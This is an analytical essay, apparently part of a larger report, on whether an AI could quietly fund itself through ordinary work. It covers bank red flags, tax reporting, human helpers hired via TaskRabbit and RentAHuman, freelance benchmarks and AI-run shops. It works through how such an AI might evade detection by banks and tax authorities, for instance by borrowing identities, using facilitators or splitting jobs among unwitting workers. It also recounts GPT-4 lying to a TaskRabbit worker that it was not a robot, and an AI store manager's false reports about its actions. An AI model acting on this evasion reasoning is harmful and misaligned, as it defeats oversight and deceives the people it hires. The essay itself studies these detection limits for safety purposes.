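US regulators have recently asked banks to be more suspicious of wages, which are about the least suspicious payments a bank can see, according to the argument about ordinary earnings. The June advisory, which President Trump ordered in May, concerns employers who hire people who lack permission to work in the United States and hide it through identity theft or payroll fraud.

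In a typical payroll scheme, a building firm hires a labour broker, who sets up a shell company. The firm writes checks to the shell company for drywall or painting. The broker cashes the checks, keeps a fee of four to ten per cent and pays the workers off the books, so nobody withholds payroll tax. Financial institutions reported over $2.5 billion in suspicious activity linked to such schemes in 2025.

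FinCEN lists 18 red flags for banks to look out for:

- Eight concern individuals. A customer's Social Security number may not match the government's records, or somebody with no background in construction may open an account for a new building firm. The rest cover such things as mail-drop addresses, heavy check-cashing, recurring payments from a small new company, cash withdrawals "for payroll" that don't suit the size of the firm, and accounts whose owners do little except send money abroad.
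- Five concern large companies. They include a history of immigration violations, payroll or payroll-tax payments that look too small for the business, repeated checks to a few newly formed firms, and workers' compensation insurance for far fewer people than the company seems to need.
- Five concern small companies. The owners may be new to the trade, or clients' money may come in while almost no payroll tax goes out. Bulk cash withdrawals, streams of small checks to many different people and signs that a young company is only a shell also count.

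This supports the tripwire view because it shows that regulators can teach banks to spot a new pattern. FinCEN published an earlier notice in August 2023 about payroll fraud in construction, and says it has since seen a significant amount of reporting on such schemes. If investigators learned what an AI's payroll looked like, they could presumably publish a similar list. But the $2.5 billion is the amount banks flagged as suspicious, and nobody has shown how much of it was criminal or how much the banks stopped.

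In one of FinCEN's own examples, two people ran a group of shell companies from 2015 to 2022, cashed about $89 million in checks for construction subcontractors and cost the government more than $38 million. A court sentenced them in April 2026. FinCEN doesn't explain what exposed them, but the scheme lasted about seven years even though it was large, criminal and involved a lot of cash, which is the kind of scheme banks know best.

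The list also leaves out most of the work an AI is likely to do, such as translation, programming and running online shops. Apart from the mismatched Social Security number, every red flag applies only to agriculture, construction, domestic service, hospitality or staffing. An AI that set up its own staffing company might match several of the signs, but one that hired people through a freelance platform would not be running a payroll.

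Regulators could extend the list to online businesses, and some of the signs would then fit a company run by an AI, which might be new and have plenty of sales, no staff, and owners who had never worked in the trade. But a legitimate small business, such as one person selling candles from home, might show the same signs. *Red Flags for Fraud* (2026), written by lawyers for Money Laundering Watch, makes a similar point about the existing list, cautioning that legitimate account holders may lawfully do the things FinCEN describes. It still says the signs should prompt closer checks. FinCEN tells banks not to treat any single red flag as decisive, and the list creates no new legal duties.

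### A borrowed name comes with a tax bill

Even if every bank and platform is satisfied, the tax authority may notice something later. In the United States, clients and payment firms report many freelance payments to the IRS under the worker's taxpayer number. Platforms in the UK and the EU report what many of their sellers earn. If an agent worked under a real translator's name without her knowledge, the tax authority could see income she had never declared. She might then get a letter about the income, and she would have every reason to dispute it.

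According to FinCEN's June advisory, when somebody works under a stolen identity, the real owner can face higher taxes and lose health care, disability and tuition benefits. This gives tax reporting an advantage over most of the bank's checks, because even when the clients are pleased, there is a victim who can prove that she didn't do the work.

But the translator may find out very late. An agent that earned $1,500 a month from January would have $18,000 by the end of the year, before the tax authority had received the annual reports. The dollar-an-hour model that Qu and colleagues mention could run on that for about two years. Any letter to the translator would come later still, and small earnings may fall below the reporting thresholds.

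Tax reporting also does little about people who agree to lend their names. A facilitator can declare the income and pay the tax on it, perhaps out of the agent's earnings. The translator who lets an agent take extra jobs through her profile has a higher income that year and expects the larger tax bill.

Another case in the advisory gives some idea of how long wages earned under a borrowed identity can go unnoticed. A man began working for a fire-equipment company in North Carolina in 2022, using the name and Social Security number of someone entitled to work in the United States. US employers must report wages to the government every year, so the victim's records should have shown a second job early on. The man pleaded guilty in July 2025, after federal agents had searched the business. A complaint from the victim may have prompted the search, though FinCEN doesn't mention one.

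## Whether hired people hide an AI or expose it

An agent that lacks a legal identity or hands can pay somebody who has them. That person might get it past a control that would otherwise stop it, but might also notice things that no bank would see. In the best-known experiment on this, run before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, an early version of the model hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and told him it wasn't a robot.

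### The worker who asked GPT-4 if it was a robot

Most retellings come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model. In its short account, the model messages the worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The worker asks whether he is talking to a robot. The model reasons that it should make up an excuse and claims to have a vision impairment, and the worker gives it the answer. Cox's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker* repeated this version in Vice.

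The testers, ARC Evals (now METR), later published a much less dramatic transcript, *The TaskRabbit example*. The researchers told the model to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, an email address, a phone number, the false name "Mary Brown" and a debit card with a $250 balance. The model had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described the pages in text. ARC Evals says this researcher was "fairly forgiving" when the model's commands were unclear.

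The model offered $20 for less than an hour's work. The worker asked only whose email address he should use, and about 15 minutes later he reported that the account was ready. By then the model had done what the researchers asked, and nobody had suspected anything.

Then it tried to log in and got another CAPTCHA. It decided to pass the puzzle to a copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. The researcher deleted that idea and wrote in a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model sent the worker a screenshot and he solved it, but the site produced a second puzzle. He then asked for the first time, with a laughing emoji, "Are you an robot that you couldn't solve ?" The model said its eyesight was the problem, and he sent the second answer. It gave him five stars and a 10% tip, on a page showing a total of $28.64. The CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model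 got back to the login page, and the researcher ended the test.

*How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical essay, argues that a fair researcher would have stopped at the failed login, since the model lied only after the hint. That is a reasonable complaint about the headlines, but ARC Evals deliberately allowed this kind of help to explore what slightly better models might do. In the later tests by Kinniment and colleagues, researchers stepped in only to get around refusals. Nobody told the model to deny being a robot, although the prompt had given it a false name to use.

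The purchase was an ordinary debit card payment of less than $30 to a well-known company for an odd job, and a bank analyst who looked at it would have found nothing to question. Taskrabbit also had little reason to examine the job. Its *Global Terms of Service* make the client responsible for deciding on the task and state that the company does not supervise or monitor the work.

The worker noticed more than either company could have. He had a real clue and asked the right question, but then he accepted a weak excuse. The client claimed to be unable to make out the images, yet had saved them and attached them to a message. The worker had just asked "Mary" for a review, and people who depend on reviews gain little from questioning a polite client further.

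He was one worker, so the test can't show how often people accept such excuses. It also can't show that an AI could have hired him on its own, because humans had supplied the identity, the account and the money. OpenAI reported that the versions ARC Evals tested were ineffective at acquiring resources. That finding is long out of date. Current models can read images and use a browser without help, but a worker today could respond much as he did.

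### What a helper knows and could tell

He was an unwitting worker, a person hired for an ordinary task who doesn't know that the client is an AI or what the task is for. An AI could also use facilitators or money mules, and they would be able to tell investigators different things.

| Helper | What the person knows | What trace the person leaves | What the person could report |
|---|---|---|---|
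| Unwitting worker | The task, the messages and the pay | A job listing, a chat log and a small payment | An odd client or an odd request |
| Facilitator | That somebody else is using the name or account | A real name on the account, and often on tax records | How the arrangement began and who gets the money |
| Money mule | Where the money came from and went next, but perhaps not why | Transfers that don't fit the person's bank profile | The accounts on either side and the instructions |

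The hired people who know the most also have the most to lose by talking. A facilitator could expose the whole arrangement but would have to admit taking part in it, while an unwitting worker can go to the police or a newspaper at little risk but may only be able to report that a client was strange.

A facilitator could also keep the money or ask for a bigger share. The account is in the facilitator's name, so the bank will normally follow the facilitator's instructions, including paying out the balance. An AI can't sue and would find it awkward to complain to anybody. It could look for a replacement, but the former facilitator would still know about the scheme and might be angry. North Korea's remote workers have relied on facilitators despite these risks, so the risks don't rule the method out.

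A money mule may know very little, but banks already look for mules, and when they find one, their staff can ask who sent the money and why.

Even an unwitting worker may hold useful evidence. The man on TaskRabbit had opened the 2Captcha account, so he knew the login, and he had the whole conversation with "Mary" on his phone or computer. If he had complained, TaskRabbit could have looked up the client's account and the debit card behind it. The card would presumably have led to the researchers, but in a real case it might lead to someone like the translator in Ohio, who would then have reason to check what her agent had been doing.

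The boundaries between these roles are blurry. A worker who agrees to register an account for a client to use is becoming a facilitator, and one who agrees to forward a payment is becoming a mule, whatever the job listing said. Krook suggests that a worker who accepted a huge transfer from an AI agent without checking it would be negligent. He bases this on a duty of care that courts may develop over time, so workers can't yet be sure whether they have one.

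### RentAHuman has plenty of people and not much work

Most TaskRabbit workers probably assume their client is human. RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, advertises that its clients are AIs. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes it as a site that connects autonomous agents with people who will do what bots can't, such as walking dogs or describing how food tastes.

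In early December 2026, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles across over 100 countries. A client describes the job and the proof it wants, then chooses a worker or lets an AI agent choose one. The site holds the payment in escrow until the client approves the proof.

Growth seems to have slowed sharply. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within about two weeks of its launch, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. By July it claimed more than 776,000, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up as a worker. If all three figures count the same thing, the site has added only about 11,000 people since the summer. Revenue was small even during the early rush. The founder, Alexander Liteplo, claims on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page that the site had 500,000 users and $20,000 in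 monthly recurring revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user per month.

It is much harder to find out how many jobs AI agents have really commissioned. Early press reports made the number sound large. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentioned more than 11,000 job ads, and Dallas Innovates' *‘RentAHuman’ Platform Includes North Texans Who Can Be Rented by AI Agents* reported 11,367 jobs posted by agents, but both took their numbers from WIRED.

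These figures probably counted places for workers, since one listing can have hundreds of places. When *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* collected every public listing on 20 February, the homepage showed 12,049 jobs, but there were only 303 listings, which together offered exactly 12,049 places. On the most natural reading of the study's figures, workers had filled about 295 of these places, or 2.4%. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded.

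In the same study, the 99 listings posted through software came from 28 account identifiers. A person can also post a job through software, and the site's own labels didn't help distinguish people from AIs, because they marked 300 of the 303 posters as human, including the posters of all 99 listings.

By the time of a later count, the labels were slightly more informative. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Removing advertisements and similar posts left 779 real requests for work. Of these, 72 (about 9%), from only 20 display names, were labelled as coming from an agent or a bot, and 676 were labelled as coming from a human. The clients or the site assign these labels, so they don't prove that an AI acted alone or that a client labelled human was a person.

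Three-quarters of the jobs with an agent or bot label involved doing something in the physical world, compared with 45% of those with a human label. This difference is consistent with the clients being software that needed people for physical tasks, but 30 of the 72 jobs were research fieldwork, and a few busy clients could account for much of the difference.

Clients had already cancelled 404 of the 779 jobs. Two rival marketplaces had one listing between them. Artificial Studio (2026), a company blog, describes an investigation for the German newspaper Die Zeit that used RentAHuman's own data, which an independent researcher had found unprotected online. The blog concludes that, contrary to popular belief, bots were not managing human workers at scale.

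Some agents do seem to have hired people. Semafor reports that one helping to run a convention noticed that supplies were low and paid somebody to deliver beer. But single-day counts miss jobs that opened and closed between counts, and nobody has published a reliable total for 2026. The evidence fits a marketplace with an enormous number of willing workers and little work.

That surplus helps a client with something to hide. The 303 listings in February had attracted 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing. A worker who finds a request suspicious can refuse it, but there may be 28 other applicants, and a refusal that nobody reports delays the client only a little.

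### Workers identify themselves more often than clients do

RentAHuman tells clients on its front page to check the verification on a worker's profile, but the page doesn't mention any identity check on clients. In 31% of the jobs YeckehZaare counted, the client asked for something that would identify the individual worker. RentAHuman also screens workers by country, and it told a JURIST writer during registration that jobs were not available in Iran.

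Older marketplaces ask more of the people who post work, at least on paper. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* requires everyone who registers to provide complete and accurate information, including anything Amazon requests to verify their identity. A client's account is also linked to an existing Amazon or Amazon Web Services account. But the TaskRabbit test worked with an account in a false name, so such rules may achieve little unless someone enforces them.

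Payment provides an indirect check. JURIST found that RentAHuman's payment page offered ordinary cards and bank transfers. Somebody had to pass a bank's identity check to get the card, even if an agent now uses it. Earlier in the year, heise online's *Rent a human* listed other ways to pay, including site credit, the payment firm Stripe and cryptocurrency wallets, which may not be tied to a verified name.

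Requiring clients to name a responsible person would give investigators somewhere to start. It would not help the workers much, because they could know that person's real name and still not know what the job is for.

Learning that the client is an AI doesn't help workers recognize a problem either. When a TaskRabbit worker asked in 2023 whether the client was a robot, a truthful answer could have exposed something, and the model lied. On RentAHuman, an agent could say yes, because AI clients are the site's selling point. As AI clients become common elsewhere, workers will stop seeing them as a reason to report a job. They would have to spot something wrong with the job itself.

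### Krook on workers who don't know the purpose

If a job turns out to have been part of a crime, the worker's legal position depends mostly on what they knew. Krook analyses this mainly under English criminal law. A person who carries out part of a crime without knowing the facts that make it criminal is an "innocent agent", and the law treats whoever arranged the crime as having committed it. In an old case, a man poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife, who handed it to their child. The child died, and the court convicted the man of murder.

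To be guilty of helping, a worker must at least know the essential facts of the crime. Krook adds that a worker who suspects the truth and deliberately does not ask may be treated as knowing it.

When a human plans a crime and others carry it out, responsibility passes up to the planner, whom a court can convict. Krook worries that an AI planner breaks this chain. Suppose a user asks an agent to make money legally and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme, hiring people to register the company and organise its meetings. The workers may think the business is genuine. The user never intended a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the agent is not a legal person, so there may be nobody a court can convict.

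Krook works through five scenarios, from an agent that breaks the law unprompted to a network of agents hiring one another. For each, he considers whether the user, the agent, the developer and the worker would be liable. Only one of the 20 results is clear liability, for a user who deliberately sets out to commit a crime. In ten, liability depends on factors such as knowledge, intent or negligence, and in the other nine the party is not liable. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* repeats this tally as evidence of a responsibility gap.

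The gap is real, but nine out of 20 is an overstatement. Five of the nine are the AI agent, which appears once in every scenario and can never be liable. In one of those scenarios the user is plainly guilty, so a person is still liable. The other four of the nine are users and developers. The workers are not among the nine, because their liability depends in every scenario on what they knew.

The tally also covers only criminal law. A victim might still be able to sue the user or the developer, although Krook points out that negligence claims are difficult when nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. JURIST notes that if a worker goes unpaid, the contract has to belong to somebody, whether the developer, the account owner or the platform, but no law yet specifies which.

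Under the innocent-agent rule, a worker who knew nothing can tell the police everything without confessing to a crime, which removes one reason to keep quiet about an AI. Krook wants workers to be strictly liable (liable without proof of intent) for risks that are common knowledge. This would give people a reason to ask questions before accepting a job, but also a reason to keep quiet if they realised halfway through that the job was wrong. Protecting workers who reported promptly might keep most of the benefit.

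Krook also considers users who hide behind false details or a shell company. The worker may then be the only human the police can identify, and is at risk of being charged because the police will be under pressure to charge someone. Finding the worker could also be very valuable to an investigation. The agent's messages may show what its user asked for and where the agent departed from those instructions, which investigators might have no other way to learn.

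### Whether more workers mean more risk for the AI

Every person an AI hires is another possible witness. If each has a chance p of reporting something that leads investigators to the AI, and there are n of them, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each worker has a 1% chance of exposing the AI, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten workers and 63% with a hundred. If each has a 0.1% chance, the total for a hundred workers is less than 10%. The per-worker percentages are made up, and real workers would not be independent of one another, but the calculation shows why the details of the work matter so much.

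JURIST and Krook both raise the concern that an agent could split a plan into errands that each look harmless. Each worker would then know less, so p in the formula falls, but the agent would need more workers, so n rises. If one person doing the whole job would report it 5% of the time, and ten people doing a tenth each would report it 0.5% of the time, the total risk of a report is still about 5%. Splitting the job helps the agent only if p falls by a larger factor than n rises.

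For many errands, hired people would probably hide an AI rather than expose it. Someone who photographs a shopfront or collects a parcel has no reason to be suspicious, so even ten such people would report nothing. Other tasks are harder to disguise, because a person who signs a lease, opens a company or accepts deliveries month after month will see a lot. So will permanent staff, such as those an AI hired for Andon Market, a real shop. These workers are also the hardest to replace, so they are in a good position to demand more money.

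Workers can talk publicly about an agent without suspecting it of a crime. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*, WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for hire on RentAHuman at $5 an hour, and no agent approached him. He then applied for jobs. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, the AI company, on behalf of a start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. He earned nothing in two days and published an article about it. Few workers can publish in a magazine, but anybody can post a complaint online, and an agent that pesters people or fails to pay them gives them reason to.

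The GPT-4 model handled this better. It was polite, paid promptly, tipped, and left a warm review. An AI that treated everyone it hired this way would give them little to complain about.

No single worker can see how the errands fit together, but the payments may show it. Help Net Security describes a hypothetical AI that pays for a whole operation from a single wallet. If it made those payments through one marketplace, that company would have every listing, message and payment in its records. The JURIST article says that no human there would ever see enough of the operation, and on an ordinary day that is probably true. The client's bank would see even less, most likely a series of payments to the same marketplace. But if one worker complained, the marketplace could look up everything else that client had ordered.

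## Whether an AI could earn enough by ordinary work

The argument about ordinary earnings assumes that an AI agent can do work for clients and earn enough to pay the people it hires. In 2023 there was almost no evidence for that. Since then, researchers have given agents real freelance projects to complete and real businesses to run.

### 240 jobs that somebody once paid for

The best evidence on freelance work is the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It is built from 240 finished projects, collected mostly from people who sell their work on Upwork. The professionals had charged a total of $143,991, or about $600 per project, and half the projects had taken them more than 11.5 hours. One project was a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of their features, and another was an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments.

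An agent gets the client's brief and files and has one attempt at the job. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The judges agreed about 94% of the time. The index's main score is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. The judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

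By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the first figure released, 16.1%. iFeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 passes out of the full 240 projects.

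Fable 5 still leads Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* in the July copy of the leaderboard, with a score of 15.8%. Nobody seems to have published a score for the stronger models released since, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best agents today would probably score higher.

Some of the improvement came from more generous test conditions. The first agents had $30 to spend per project. They also had only an hour to work, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI. The agents in the July tests had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. An AI working for itself could arrange most of these conditions, so the July score is more useful here.

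### What an attempt earns and what it costs

If a client pays V dollars for acceptable work and nothing otherwise, the agent has a chance p of producing acceptable work, and each attempt costs c, then its expected profit per attempt is

p × V − c

At a 15.8% success rate and $600 per success, Fable 5 would earn an average of about $95 per attempt. The testers let it spend up to $150 per attempt. If it always spent the full amount, it would lose about $55 per attempt and would need a 25% success rate to break even.

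The other two models in the July update had a cap of $50:

| Model | Share of work accepted | Expected income per attempt | Spending cap | Share needed to break even at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 | 25% |

On these figures, Opus 4.8 just breaks even and Fable 5, the most capable model, loses money. Its extra skill is worth $45 per attempt but could cost another $100.

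However, average spending must have been below the cap, because the Center for AI Safety chose caps that the models would not reach on too many projects. The center doesn't say how far below. If Fable 5 spent less than $95 on average, it would already have covered its costs.

The $600 figure may also be too high. A few projects that cost more than $10,000 pull up the average, and the median price was only $200. At that price, an agent that spent $150 on every attempt would need to succeed 75% of the time. The projects that agents completed in 2025 were also cheaper than average. The six that Manus got right were worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each. If Fable 5's successes were equally cheap, its income per attempt would be about $45. The center's update gives no dollar total for Fable 5, so it's hard to say whether its successes were that cheap.

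Costs can also change quickly. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, and *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) lists Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens it reads and $50 per million it writes. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. A similar cut for Fable 5 would lower the $150 cap to $30 and the break-even rate from 25% to 5%.

I would not make much of the $55 loss, then — it could easily be a profit by now.

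The other 84% of clients are a more serious problem. An agent that took jobs at random would disappoint about five clients for every one it satisfied. The disappointed clients would ask for refunds and leave bad reviews, which would soon give the platform a reason to look at the account.

### Choosing the right jobs

Freelancers don't take jobs at random, and an AI wouldn't have to either. The translator in Ohio never bids for 3D animation.

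Writing software is the obvious way for an AI to earn money. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, or 92%, and all 63 cost $75. That is about $1.30 per success, so the agent would make money even if clients paid only $5 for such a task. The tasks were short and clearly specified, with a median run of 5.4 minutes, and no client was paying for them. Even so, $1.30 is far less than a programmer would normally charge.

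The RLI contains little work of this kind. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development, the part of a website that visitors don't see, because the judges couldn't easily assess it in their web viewer. Brand and Burnham point out that the index leans towards multimedia because people have to be able to inspect the output. They also describe GDPval, an OpenAI test made up mostly of research and writing tasks from 44 occupations. By February 2026, the best model's work on that test was at least as good as an expert's 74% of the time. So the 15.8% largely reflects work that an AI trying to earn money could avoid.

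An AI would still have to know which jobs to avoid. The time a job takes a person is a poor guide, because the Center for AI Safety found that models were no more likely to fail at longer projects. Transcribing music, for example, can be quick for a professional, but current models cannot do it. Agents also tend to overrate their own work.

The center tried using an AI judge in place of people, and it passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, but people had accepted only 8.3%. If Opus 4.8 sent clients only the work this judge approved, more than half of those clients would receive work they wouldn't accept, even if the judge never rejected anything good. Software has an advantage here too, since an agent can run its code to see whether it works.

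Brand and Burnham mainly criticize these benchmarks for leaving out the client. Each task gives the agent one complete set of instructions and takes one answer. Real clients explain part of what they want, then explain the rest after seeing a draft. The tasks also leave out the wider business, such as a company's policies and plans. Brand and Burnham expect models with high scores to be useful assistants, but that doesn't mean the models could replace whole jobs. These omissions probably make the scores too optimistic, although a real client might ask for changes to a flawed draft that the RLI would fail.

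The benchmarks also don't test whether an agent can win the job, though some changes in the market should help an agent with a new account and low prices. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by two UCLA researchers of 49,610 Upwork freelancers. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, a freelancer's profile, education and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired after ChatGPT appeared, while the hourly rate became a better one.

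But clients have the same models, so they have less reason to pay a freelancer for work an AI can do easily. Demand in the categories exposed to AI fell by about 7%. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, reports that postings for translation fell by 20% in 2025 and those for writing by 32%. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by another 29.3% in the first half of 2026.

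Some work pays better. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets. But according to Huxiu, nearly half of the IT jobs in new AI fields require expert-level experience, which a new account can't show.

An agent working through the translator's profile would find it much easier to earn money, because she already has clients and good reviews. She may also pay for the agent's subscription, in which case it wouldn't need to break even, since every dollar it diverted would be a gain.

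### Luna's shop

An AI can earn money by selling things without needing a freelance profile. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, has tried this several times. Its best-known trial is Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. The founders signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and the goal of turning a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* quotes Luna's forecast of a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

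Luna chose the stock, set the prices, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes an unmarked shopfront, no price tags and odd stock, including four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. Luna also made mistakes with the staff schedule. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), adds that it made false statements about its actions and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

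In August, Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on lateness and then forgotten it, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

The latest reports are from September. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGATE reporter who found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. Screens in the shop showed that the $100,000 was down to $60,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens. The balance had fallen by about $8,000 a month over about five months, though some of that presumably went on opening the shop.

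This is a poor result, but the shop isn't a very rigorous test of whether an AI can make money. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Andon Labs says the shop is not a commercial venture, and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes it as part shop and part social experiment. Customers have to pick up a corded phone and tell Luna what they want to buy.

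Andon Labs' founders hold the shop's lease, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company formally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay, so the shop doesn't show that an AI could open one by itself either. A bank looking at the account would see a real company with real owners and a small payroll.

### A café and fifteen small businesses

The company's café in Stockholm, which opened in the same month, has also struggled. Its manager, Mona, is an agent based on Google's Gemini and started with $21,000. Mona arranged the electricity, got permits for outdoor seating and advertised for staff. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm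 café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that six months later the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

A shop and a café have to pay for rent and stock, which an online business can mostly avoid. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the results of a test of online businesses that Andon Labs ran at the end of November with three of the newest models. Each model started five businesses and had 77 hours to make a profit. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account and a debit card. The rules banned unsolicited messages to customers and required delivery within 24 hours.

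| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It also turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor, because it applied the delivery rule too strictly.

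Fable 5.2 sold permit reports to builders and same-day funeral programmes to strangers who had clicked on its advertisements. About 1.7% of those clicks led to a purchase, compared with roughly 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same advertising would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue. Total spending was around $1,710, so Fable 5.2 would still have lost about $70, not counting the cost of the model.

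Three days is a very short time to build a business, and 11 sales is a tiny sample. But Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular human help. Fable 5.2 came fairly close to a meaningful profit without that help, though Andon Labs had provided the accounts. An AI may well be able to run a small, profitable online business within a year or so, if one can't already.

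### Seventeen accounts for a million dollars

Suppose an AI does learn to earn steadily. A freelancer whose account takes in $60,000 a year would not interest most banks. The translator's would take in $66,000 with her agent's extra jobs, of which the agent earns $18,000. The number of such accounts an AI would need is the sum it wants within a year divided by what each account earns:

| Sum needed within a year | Accounts earning $60,000 | Accounts earning an extra $18,000 |
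|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2 | 6 |
| $1 million | 17 | 56 |
| $1 billion | about 16,700 | about 55,600 |

These are takings before any costs, so the real numbers would be higher. Each account also needs a verified person behind it.

Even $60,000 a year may be unusually high for a freelance platform. The experienced freelancers who supplied projects for the RLI had earned an average of $23,364 in total on Upwork, over 2,341 hours of work, or about $10 an hour. At that rate, earning $60,000 in a year would take around 6,000 hours, or more than 16 hours every day. An AI paid by the project wouldn't have to report its hours, but finishing a large number of projects might still look strange.

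The quality of an agent's work also affects whether its account looks like a normal freelancer's. Earning $60,000 at $600 per project takes 100 accepted projects. With Fable 5's success rate on the RLI, an agent would have to attempt about 630, and about 530 clients would get work they wouldn't accept. With a 92% success rate, it would attempt 109 and have only nine rejected, which would look normal for a freelancer, unlike 530.

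More accounts also mean more people who could expose the AI. If each account holder had a 1% chance per year of doing so, the chance that at least one of 17 would expose it in a given year would be about 16%. With 16,700 account holders, it would be about 81% even if each had only a one-in-10,000 chance. The individual chances are invented, and the calculation assumes that account holders act independently, but an operation of that size would need almost perfect secrecy.

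Whether this limits a dangerous plan depends on the plan's cost, which nobody knows. Some plans might need very little money. The dollar-an-hour model that Qu and colleagues mention would cost about $8,800 to run for a year, so one account earning $60,000 a year could pay for six copies with some money left over. An AI that relied mainly on hacking or persuasion might never need a second account. Karnofsky's hostile population of AIs would need far more. Running a million copies at the same price would cost nearly $9 billion a year, which is what about 146,000 such accounts would earn. An AI paying for that through freelance work would stop looking like an ordinary freelancer long before it earned enough, unless it stole most of the computing power.

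A company could grow much larger without adding account holders. A software firm with one owner and one bank account can take in about $1 million a year from 1,700 customers paying $50 a month. If the owner has told the bank what the firm sells, those payments are as unremarkable as the translator's. This is probably the strongest objection to the idea that staying ordinary means staying small, at least for sums in the millions. But the firm would have to find customers, which is what agents have been worst at so far. A billion dollars would be much harder to earn quietly, because a firm that grew that fast would attract competitors, investors and journalists, all wanting to know who ran it.

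## Two human precedents: the 9/11 hijackers and North Korea's remote workers

People have already hidden their purposes behind ordinary-looking transactions. The 9/11 hijackers lived in the United States on bank transfers and debit cards. For years, North Korean programmers have drawn salaries from American companies under other people's names. Both cases show what banks and employers noticed and how long it took them.

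### Nineteen ordinary bank customers

The best account of the hijackers' money is *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, by Roth, Greenburg and Wille of the 9/11 Commission's staff. It puts the cost of the plot at $400,000 to $500,000. Al Qaeda, which had about $30 million a year to spend, supplied nearly all of it. Around $300,000 passed through the hijackers' US bank accounts over nearly two years. An AI would need only five freelance accounts, each taking in $60,000, to match that in a year, before costs.

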